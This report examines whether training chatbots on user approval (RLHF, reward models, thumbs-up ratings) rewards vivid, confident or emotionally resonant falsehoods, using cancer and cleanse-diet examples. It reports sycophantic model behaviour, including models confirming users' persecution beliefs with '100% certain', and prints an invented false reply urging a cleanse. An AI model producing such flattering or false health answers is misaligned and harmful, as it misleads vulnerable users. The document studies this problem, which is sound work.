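# Does training chatbots on user approval reward emotionally gripping falsehoods?

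## How approval enters a chatbot's training, and what the charge is

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, so the companies that build chatbots train their models further, partly by rewarding answers that people say they like. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made language models much more useful. But people may like an answer because it is vivid, confidently worded or moving, which has led to the suspicion that a model trained on what they like may come to produce such answers whether or not they are true.

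The suspicion is older than ChatGPT. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, credit the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra with an early form of it, from 2021: training on human judgments may exploit weaknesses in those judgments, producing outputs that appeal to the evaluator but are wrong. This is an obvious worry with health questions, because the person asking is often frightened and can rarely check the answer.

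### From raw text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers set the model's parameters at random and then adjust them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). Nobody grades answers at this stage. Text from the internet includes medical textbooks and advertisements for miracle cures, and a pretrained model can continue either.

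Next, developers fine-tune the model to imitate examples of good answers. People or a stronger model write these answers in response to a range of prompts.

Approval enters in the third stage, preference-based training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the second stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, and compared the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts for the third. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

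From these pairs the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula links the numbers to the choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Adding ten to both rewards changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference. Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to rewards. If 60 people out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(60/40),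 or about 0.41.

The formula rests on a theory of choice that, as Zeng and colleagues recount, researchers first used to study perception and how people choose between modes of transport. In this theory, each person perceives an option's reward plus some random noise, and picks whichever option then looks better. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but a preference that most people share becomes part of the reward. The pairs don't record why people preferred the winner. If 60 people in 100 prefer one answer for its accuracy, and in another pair 60 in 100 prefer one for its soothing tone, the rewards differ by 0.41 in both pairs. InstructGPT's contractors also marked whether an answer contained invented facts, but Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model to the rankings alone.

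The last step is optimisation. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developers try to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the starting model is the one that came out of the second stage. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for different answers move away from the original ones. A small β means a weak penalty, and so strong optimisation pressure.

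The penalty is there because the reward model is imprecise. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and in one test the reward models predicted about 72 per cent of the choices made by the people whose rankings they had learned from. A chatbot trained too hard to raise its score drifts toward answers that the reward model overrates. No person was there to correct such errors in InstructGPT's last step, because the roughly 31,000 prompts carried no human labels and the reward model scored the answers.

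Developers can also use the same data in other ways. In best-of-N, they leave the model unchanged, draw N answers from it and keep the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimisation, which the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as much easier to implement, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Neither method changes what people chose or why. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimisation can amplify a bias that people's choices have put into the reward.

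### Whose approval it is

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father has a tumour and asks whether a cleansing diet could shrink it. Two very different people might rate the reply.

One source of approval is the annotator, who is paid to compare answers, usually to questions that other people asked. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Annotators usually have no personal stake in the answer and may have time to check it. But they have to guess what the user wanted, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, and their judgments depend heavily on what the developer asks of them. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when the goals conflicted. It asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

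The other is the man himself, who can press a thumbs-up button. He knows what he meant, but he also hopes for a yes, follows no rating guidelines, and usually sees only one answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways the company uses such feedback for ChatGPT. It can serve as a reward signal in training, as it did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI also uses it in A/B tests, where a small number of users try a candidate model and the company looks at their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their usage before deciding on a release. User approval can therefore help decide which model the public gets even if no thumbs-up ratings were used to train it.

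Evidence about annotator feedback does not settle what user feedback does. An experiment might show that careful annotators catch a false health claim nine times in ten, but leave open whether a son frightened for his father would catch it. Both annotators and users usually rate the answer before anyone knows how the father fares. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note more generally that most preference data capture short-term preferences, so a model optimised on them may fail to serve people's long-term interests.

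### What else shapes a model in 2026

User approval is only one of the things that current chatbots are trained on. OpenAI lists several things it tries to reward: correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its written specification of good behaviour (the Model Spec), and user approval. It does not say how much weight each one gets, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which of them is responsible for a finished model's behaviour.

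Written specifications now play a large part in training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trains its models toward a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user" and that Claude should avoid being sycophantic. It also warns about technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, a concern close to the charge considered here. Such a document shapes a model's behavior only to the extent that training instills it, and feedback from a model is one way to do that. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the text to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. In experiments on its own models, Anthropic combined documents of this sort with example answers to difficult questions and a varied set of reinforcement-learning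 tasks.

Other rewards come from programs that check the answer, for example by running code against tests or verifying a proof. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a checkable reward favours wrong answers, someone has specified it badly, whereas a reward model that favours agreeable answers may accurately reflect what people chose. No program can check the answer to the son's question about the diet. For health advice written in ordinary prose, developers have to rely on somebody's judgment.

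Chatbot training still uses human approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback still plays a central role. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

### Four answers to one question

Here are four invented replies to the son. They are about the same length, so length cannot explain why a reader would prefer one.

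| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | There is no good evidence that it can. Strict diets often cause weight loss, which may make cancer treatment harder to tolerate. Before your father changes what he eats, it would be sensible to ask his oncology team or a hospital dietitian. | There is some evidence that it can. Cleansing diets may remove toxins on which certain tumours depend, and the tumour may then get smaller over several weeks. Before your father starts, it would be sensible to read about the different programmes available. |
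| Gripping | No. A cleanse will not starve the tumour; it will starve your father, just when he needs every ounce of strength for treatment. You are frightened and you want to do something. Ring his oncology team tomorrow and ask what he should eat. | Yes. Toxins are the fuel and the tumour is the fire: cut off the fuel and it burns out. Your father's body knows how to heal, and you have just found the way to help it. Start the cleanse tonight, while he is strong. |

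A gripping answer is one that is vivid, confident or emotionally resonant. The two answers in the bottom row are all three, so an experiment using them couldn't show which quality made a reader prefer them. A gripping falsehood is a gripping answer whose main claim is false or misleading, like the one at the bottom right.

This is easy to confuse with an error learned from bad information. The internet has plenty of pages that recommend cleanses, and a model may repeat their claims. The plain false answer could well have come about that way. The gripping one could have too, and nobody can tell by reading it. Approval would be implicated if the gripping falsehood turned up more often after preference-based training than it did in the starting model.

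Sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unsound, only partly overlaps with the charge. The son hopes for a yes, so the gripping false answer is also sycophantic. But if he had asked about a biopsy and the chatbot had told him that the needle would scatter cancer through his father's whole body, the answer would have been vivid, frightening and false without being sycophantic, because he didn't want to hear it. A flat "yes, that sounds right" to a user who is sure the cleanse is working would be sycophantic but not gripping. This distinction limits how far research on sycophancy applies to the charge. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, count an answer as a sycophantic failure only if the prompt signals a false belief and the answer endorses it, so their results bear directly on agreement, and on vividness or emotional pull only by analogy.

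The last possibility is ornament, in which training moves a model from a plain true answer to a gripping true one. This changes the model's style without making it less accurate, so it doesn't support the charge, whether one dislikes the style or thinks it serves a frightened person better. By itself, a finding that chatbots are becoming more emphatic or more emotional shows only this change in style.

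### The charge in five premises

Put as an argument, the charge has five premises, and different evidence would refute each of them.

1. People approve of gripping answers more than of plain answers that are equally true. Experiments that varied only the manner of an answer, and found that people were indifferent or liked the plain version better, would refute this.
2. People often miss the falsehood in a gripping answer. This fails if ordinary readers who see the fuel-and-fire answer, with no hint that something may be wrong, mostly recognise it as false and mark it down.
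3. Reward models learn this taste. To test it, one can score answers like the four above. The premise is wrong if the gripping ones earn no more than plain ones of equal truth, or if false answers reliably land below true ones however well written they are.
4. Optimisation strengthens the taste. Here the evidence would come from raising the pressure, for example by keeping the best of 4 answers, then of 16, then of 64. If gripping falsehoods stayed as rare as in the starting model, or grew rarer, the premise would fall.
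5. Accuracy falls as a result, including in health. Refuting this takes two versions of one model that differ only in the preference-based step, with the trained version at least as accurate as the other, on health questions too.

The first two premises depend on each other more than the list suggests. In an invented example, a gripping manner adds 0.4 to an answer's reward in a reader's eyes, and a falsehood subtracts 1.0, but only if the reader notices it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, readers who notice the falsehood still choose the gripping false answer over the plain true one 35 per cent of the time, and readers who do not notice choose it 60 per cent of the time. If one reader in three notices, the false answer wins 52 per cent of the comparisons. The true answer wins more often only if more than about 40 per cent of readers notice. So people can care about truth much more than style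 and still, as a group, reward the falsehood if enough of them miss it. A weakness for vivid phrasing also need not do harm if readers are good at catching errors.

Early evidence pointed against the fifth premise. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of its answers, against 41 per cent for GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from. This large improvement in a model trained on approval does not refute the premise. GPT-3 had been through neither the training on example answers nor the preference-based step, so we cannot tell from these figures what the preference-based step did by itself. Annotators can also check a summary against its source much more easily than they can check a claim about tumours.

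## What people approve of in an answer besides its truth

The first premise is that people prefer gripping answers to plain ones that are equally true. Each trait of a gripping answer needs to be tested separately, because people might reward confidence but ignore emotional tone or vividness. Agreeing with the user is a different trait, but it often accompanies these three, and some of the largest experiments have studied it.

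On present evidence, people like answers that take their side, up to a point, and give lower ratings to answers that sound unsure. It is less clear that they reward an emotional tone for its own sake, and the evidence on vividness is only indirect.

### Agreement

In their sycophancy study, Sharma and colleagues tried to work out why people had preferred one answer to the other in 15,000 pairs. The pairs came from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train assistants to be helpful. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, authoritative or empathetic. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of an answer being chosen, with the other features held constant. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained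 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs came first, followed by sounding authoritative and being empathetic. People also rewarded truthfulness, which came fifth. All the effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent. The order changed when the researchers varied their analysis, but matching the user's beliefs always stayed near the top.

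On the reward scale from the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56 per cent chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward gap of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. In the earlier invented example, where a gripping manner added 0.4 to the reward, the true answer won only if more than about 40 per cent of readers noticed the falsehood. With 0.24 instead, that threshold falls to about 25 per cent. But effects add up in this kind of model, so an answer with two such traits would gain 0.48, and nearly half of readers would have to notice the falsehood for the true answer to win.

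These are associations in existing data, and GPT-4 supplied the labels, so a falsehood that GPT-4 failed to detect counted as truthful. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a test of common false beliefs and from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. For each, they prepared an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a sycophantic answer that agreed. To make each sycophantic answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

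The crowdworkers did not hold these misconceptions, though, so the sycophantic answers weren't agreeing with anything they believed. The experiment shows that a persuasive falsehood can win over people who didn't already believe it, but it doesn't measure how much people like being agreed with.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this on the people a chatbot agrees with. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. In 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

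The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or challenged them. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the endorsing model 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, the endorsing model left people about 25 per cent more convinced they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many did not see the agreement as flattery.

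The experiment had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of being criticised. This hardly matters for the son who asks whether a cleanse will shrink his father's tumour, since an honest answer has to disappoint him. A larger problem with using this experiment to support the charge is that the disputes were about who had behaved badly, and a forum's verdict on that is not a fact in the way that a cleanse's effect on a tumour is.

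Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that chatbots can also agree too much for users' liking. Their 1,500 participants each made ten economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before most of these decisions, they chatted with either an ordinary chatbot or one prompted to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable, which are tiny differences. They were also slightly less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this is weak. The choice of model made a larger difference, with participants rating GPT-4o 0.18 points less useful than the newer GPT-5.2.

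The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some sycophancy with more of it. Their ordinary chatbot already gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, and they suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation that users like best. People may also want endorsement less when choosing an investment than after a row with a friend. If the taste for agreement does level off, training on approval should eventually stop making chatbots more agreeable, but they could by then be much more agreeable than is good for the user.

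### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident answers sounded by giving several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

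The cautious answers got the worst ratings for quality, and the assertive ones did slightly better than ordinary answers. Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The crowdworkers generally found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. A confident manner can therefore help a false answer both because people like the manner and because it makes them less likely to notice the falsehood.

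Part of this has innocent explanations. Good answers may simply sound more confident. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. In a separate experiment in the same paper, refusals lowered overall ratings more than any other fault, and far more than factual errors did. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their comparison of errors, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, so some readers may have marked them down for saying less. Answers also don't have to sound confident to get a good rating. Command 52B's answers were less assertive than Llama 2 13B's at the same rated quality.

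People say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), every participant thought this was important, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high". But one participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer.

People may think less of an answer that admits doubt, even when the admission helps them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which participants read one partner's reply to an instruction to place a puzzle piece and judged whether the piece was in the right place. Their average correctness rating was 77.6 out of 100 after a generic reply and 56.1 after a hedged one. But they also accepted only 36.4 per cent of wrong moves after a hedged reply, compared with 78.3 per cent after a generic one. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes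 a similar result from a 2024 experiment with search answers. Kim and colleagues found that when the model hedged in the first person, people got more of their own answers right, but they trusted its answers less and were more reluctant to act on them.

Neither study measured approval directly, and someone can be grateful for a hedge even if it makes them think the answer is probably wrong. But if raters do mark an answer down because they trust it less, training on their ratings would discourage hedges that help people catch mistakes. The amount of harm depends on the model's calibration. Preferring confident answers is sensible if the model sounds sure only when it is usually right. It becomes a problem when the model can sound sure whether or not it is right, as the models in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did when instructed to.

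### Emotional tone and vividness

The best-known result on emotional tone comes from medicine. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals then compared the answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6 per cent of their judgments and rated them much higher for quality. They also rated 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 per cent of the physicians' answers.

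We can't tell from this study whether the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers for their empathy. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so they differed in how much they explained as well as in tone. The physicians were volunteers writing on a public forum, so their answers are a poor sample of how doctors talk to patients. The evaluators were professionals rather than the people who had asked the questions. Most importantly, they did not assess accuracy separately, though they could consider it when judging quality. So we don't know how many of the preferred answers contained mistakes, or whether the evaluators would have preferred a kind answer with a mistake to a curt but correct one.

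One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments tested the effects of tone and content separately. Its 804 participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour in the dispute, written in either a warm, informal, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. In both styles, people responded more favourably when the reply told them they had done nothing wrong. Warmth made no detectable difference to how highly they rated the reply's quality, how competent they thought the model was or whether they would use it again. It mattered only for how much moral integrity they saw in the model, where endorsement had a smaller advantage over criticism in the warm style.

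This is only modest evidence against the premise where emotional tone is concerned, because the participants were imagining a quarrel, and someone frightened about a tumour may care more about tone. In the comparison data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, empathetic answers had one of the larger advantages, while friendliness came well down the list. People may value empathy but barely notice friendliness, possibly because empathy involves responding to the particular person's situation, while a friendly manner can be applied to any answer.

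The nearest evidence on vividness also comes from the data from Sharma and colleagues. Being engaging ranked sixth, just behind truthfulness, while being entertaining ranked much lower and being funny ranked last. None of these is quite the same as being vivid. An answer could be engaging because it has a good example or a striking image, or only because it ends with a question.

A direct test would change only the imagery. Readers would compare "strict diets often cause weight loss, which may make treatment harder to tolerate" with a version that says the diet may starve the patient just when treatment demands strength. Both versions would include "may" and match in length and sympathy. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues made a comparison like this. The gap matters because the charge is partly about images like the fuel and the fire. For vividness, the first premise remains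 a reasonable guess.

### What users rate highly in real conversations

Most of these ratings came from paid participants, many of whom were judging answers to somebody else's question. *Who's in Charge?* looked at people using Claude for their own purposes. Sharma, the first author of both this paper and the sycophancy study, worked with a largely different team to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest, so the researchers could find patterns without reading anyone's chats.

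The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. The first of these, reality distortion potential, is the closest to the emotionally gripping falsehoods this report asks about. The researchers called it severe if the assistant confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. In Anthropic's medical example, a user fears a rare disease because of generic symptoms, and Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats.

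Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate potential, which includes validating questionable beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 245. In conversations about healthcare and wellness, roughly 5 per cent had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds. These figures are approximate. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level, but that still allows many moderate cases to be confused with severe ones.

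Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting reality, followed by unwarranted precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. In one group of severe cases, users believed they were being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". These answers were both agreeable and extremely confident. They therefore fit the description of gripping falsehoods well, but nobody can tell which of the two traits appealed to the users.

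To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8 per cent of them. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three kinds. The pattern held across subject areas, so differences between topics, such as relationships and code, don't alone explain it.

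They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. When users had apparently taken on value judgments that weren't their own or acted against their values, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it. But in cases of reality distortion, where users had adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, the rate was still above average.

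The method partly builds in both results, including the one that appears to support the charge, that people who have been misled remain grateful. The researchers identified harmful actions and value judgments largely through expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give poor ratings. They identified adopted beliefs partly through remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Anyone who later realized the belief was false, but never returned to say so, would count as satisfied or not appear at all.

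Sharma and colleagues are also cautious about the ratings. Users choose whether to rate, and may do so mainly when an answer is unusually good or bad, so their ratings support few conclusions about ordinary users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so the user may have been responding to something other than the flagged part. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply, which is the comparison the first premise needs. Thumbs-up rates also rose from about 73 per cent in December 2024 to about 84 per cent in October 2025, and the share of flagged conversations rose too. Because the researchers compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, some of the difference may come from timing.

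The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had a model write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. For each of these they drew 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. The share of disempowering replies barely changed as N rose, so the reward model did not favour them, as user feedback seemed to, but it did not reduce them either.

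That result comes from artificial prompts and combines all three kinds of disempowerment, so it doesn't show how the reward model treats false beliefs specifically. The model that sorted the replies was also noisy, and sometimes separated replies that gave identical advice. In one published pair, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old another ten minutes of television. Both replies advise holding firm. The one that only gives instructions scored 1.246, and the one that adds that the parent knows the child best scored 0.559. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the more directive reply would be preferred about two times in three. The researchers chose the pair to illustrate the problem, but many parents would reasonably want the more directive reply.

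### Wanting comfort as well as facts

One objection to this whole line of research is that people want more from a chatbot than true statements. Someone whose father has cancer may want reassurance, company, or just to be told what to do next, and it isn't irrational to prefer an answer that provides it. On this view, it is a mistake for studies to treat such preferences as a bias, as if people should judge answers only by their accuracy.

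Much of the objection is right. The first premise doesn't imply that preferring warmth or directness is a mistake, and the kinder of two equally true answers is usually better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some validation may even help people think. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot flattered people and favoured their first inclination, yet talking to it made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer and tended to move their decisions away from their starting point. The researchers suggest that a little flattery can make people more willing to take in new information.

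But wanting comfort is different from wanting to be deceived. One test is whether the person would still approve of the answer after learning that its main claim was false. The gripping true answer in the previous section passes, since the assistant tells the son that he is frightened and wants to do something, then sends him to the oncology team. The gripping false answer comforts him only while he believes that the cleanse will work. Above all, he wants his father to live, and the answer would make that less likely. A patient who would rather not hear the odds of survival is a harder case, but an assistant can respect such a wish by leaving the odds out, without inventing better ones.

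A thumbs-up can't make this distinction. It looks the same whether the son was grateful for the sympathy or for the false hope.

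## Whether people notice that a convincing health answer is false

The second premise is that people often fail to notice when a gripping answer is false. Testing this requires measuring how differently people treat false answers and true ones. Measuring their overall trust in chatbots isn't enough, because someone who believes every answer and someone who doubts every answer are equally bad at telling false answers from true ones.

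People seem to judge true and false health answers similarly when they read a single answer and look nothing up. They are better at telling them apart when they can compare answers or check them. But many people never check, and those who do are not usually prompted by the error.

### Wrong answers that readers called valid

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested lay readers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their combined verdicts, 56 per cent of the answers were high accuracy and 44 per cent were low. The researchers picked 30 of each and added 30 of the doctors' answers.

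In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them, while imagining that they were the patient.

| Average rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

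The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on every measure, though none of these differences was statistically significant. However, participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, so comparing the two sets of GPT-3 answers is a better test of whether people detect errors. Participants rejected 13 per cent of the low-accuracy answers and 5 per cent of the high-accuracy ones. The errors therefore raised the rejection rate by only about eight percentage points, and even that difference may be partly chance.

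Some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been false, so lay readers may have been right to accept them. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group. The physicians who sorted the answers also seem to have known that an AI wrote them. When six other physicians rated the GPT-3 and HealthTap answers without knowing the source, they found the two sets about equally accurate.

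These answers were also short, at about 40 words on average, and not especially gripping, judging by the published examples. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, and that the usual treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know what causes the condition can't tell that the second answer is worse. So a false answer can get past a lay reader without vivid images or an assured tone, as long as it concerns something the reader knows little about. If it has them too, they can win approval, and the reader won't mark the answer down for being false.

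Readers who lack the facts may go by whether the advice sounds right. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations with a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The advice's credibility depended more on how intuitive it was than on who gave it. Credibility ratings don't measure whether readers notice that advice is false, but they suggest why the cleanse might appeal to the son whose father has a tumour. The idea that poison feeds a disease and that removing the poison starves it is easier to grasp than the reason a patient should avoid losing weight during treatment.

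### What a conversational manner adds

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes people trust a chatbot that is giving them misinformation, using a preregistered experiment with 477 participants. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the researchers told participants they were trying out a new ChatGPT-based health assistant named Aida. Everyone actually got the same scripted conversation containing false health claims, each of which stayed on screen for about eight seconds.

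In the conversational version, Aida greeted people, made small talk, referred back to things they had mentioned and displayed her replies letter by letter, as if typing. The plainer version did none of this. The researchers also varied people's options for checking the claims. Some were offered no way to check, some saw a "verify" button that didn't work, some had to check before going on, and the rest could choose whether to check.

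People trusted the conversational Aida more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less inclined to stereotype her as mechanical and unfeeling when she chatted. But as Век reports, the style did not make people think Aida was more accurate or objective, so the newspaper's headline about chatbots making people believe false advice overstates the result. The experiment also can't tell us whether people would have trusted a truthful Aida more, because the planted claims were false in every version.

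Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, compared right answers with wrong ones, though on general knowledge rather than health. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The others got a warm one, which gave the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

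The warm version of the chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer when that answer was wrong. The estimated effect was nearly as large for right answers, though it just missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to follow the chatbot in general, without making them much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It had no detectable effect on how many questions they got right.

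If warmth helps true and false answers equally, training on approval wouldn't favour a warm falsehood over a warm truth. It could still favour a warm falsehood over a plain truth, which is the comparison that matters here. Neither experiment tested vividness or confidence, though, and a greeting with emojis is very different from the sympathy a frightened person might respond to.

Yazan and colleagues also found good evidence that people can detect errors. The odds that participants chose the chatbot's answer were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. However, participants could search the web and earned a small bonus for correct answers. Few people asking a chatbot about a symptom would get a bonus for being right, though they might have a stronger reason to care.

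### Who checks, and when

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. There was no detectable difference in how much people checked right and wrong answers, so they seemed to check out of habit or general distrust.

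*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on AI search engines. People were more likely to check information they already doubted, but prompts to verify did not make them check more. This weakens the hope that users will catch gripping falsehoods, because people whose doubts an answer has removed no longer have the main reason to check it.

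In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people who verified Aida's claims found the information much less credible and then trusted Aida less. But merely seeing a button made almost no difference, and only 61 of the 122 people who were free to choose checked the claims.

A built-in check on claims that the researchers know to be false is close to a best case for catching falsehoods. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers, but consulting another AI did. This may be because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results often mislead. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, in which searching online raised the chance of rating a false or misleading article as true by 18 to 22 per cent.

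Results on medical questions are also mixed. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues described in the previous section, people who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and gave more accurate answers. But according to Yazan and colleagues, people with access to the AI checked less and did worse overall than people without it.

### Liking, believing and acting

These experiments measured satisfaction, trust, perceived accuracy and willingness to follow advice, which are easy to confuse. Someone can like an answer without believing its main claim, or believe the claim without acting on it. Trust falls somewhere between liking and believing, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side.

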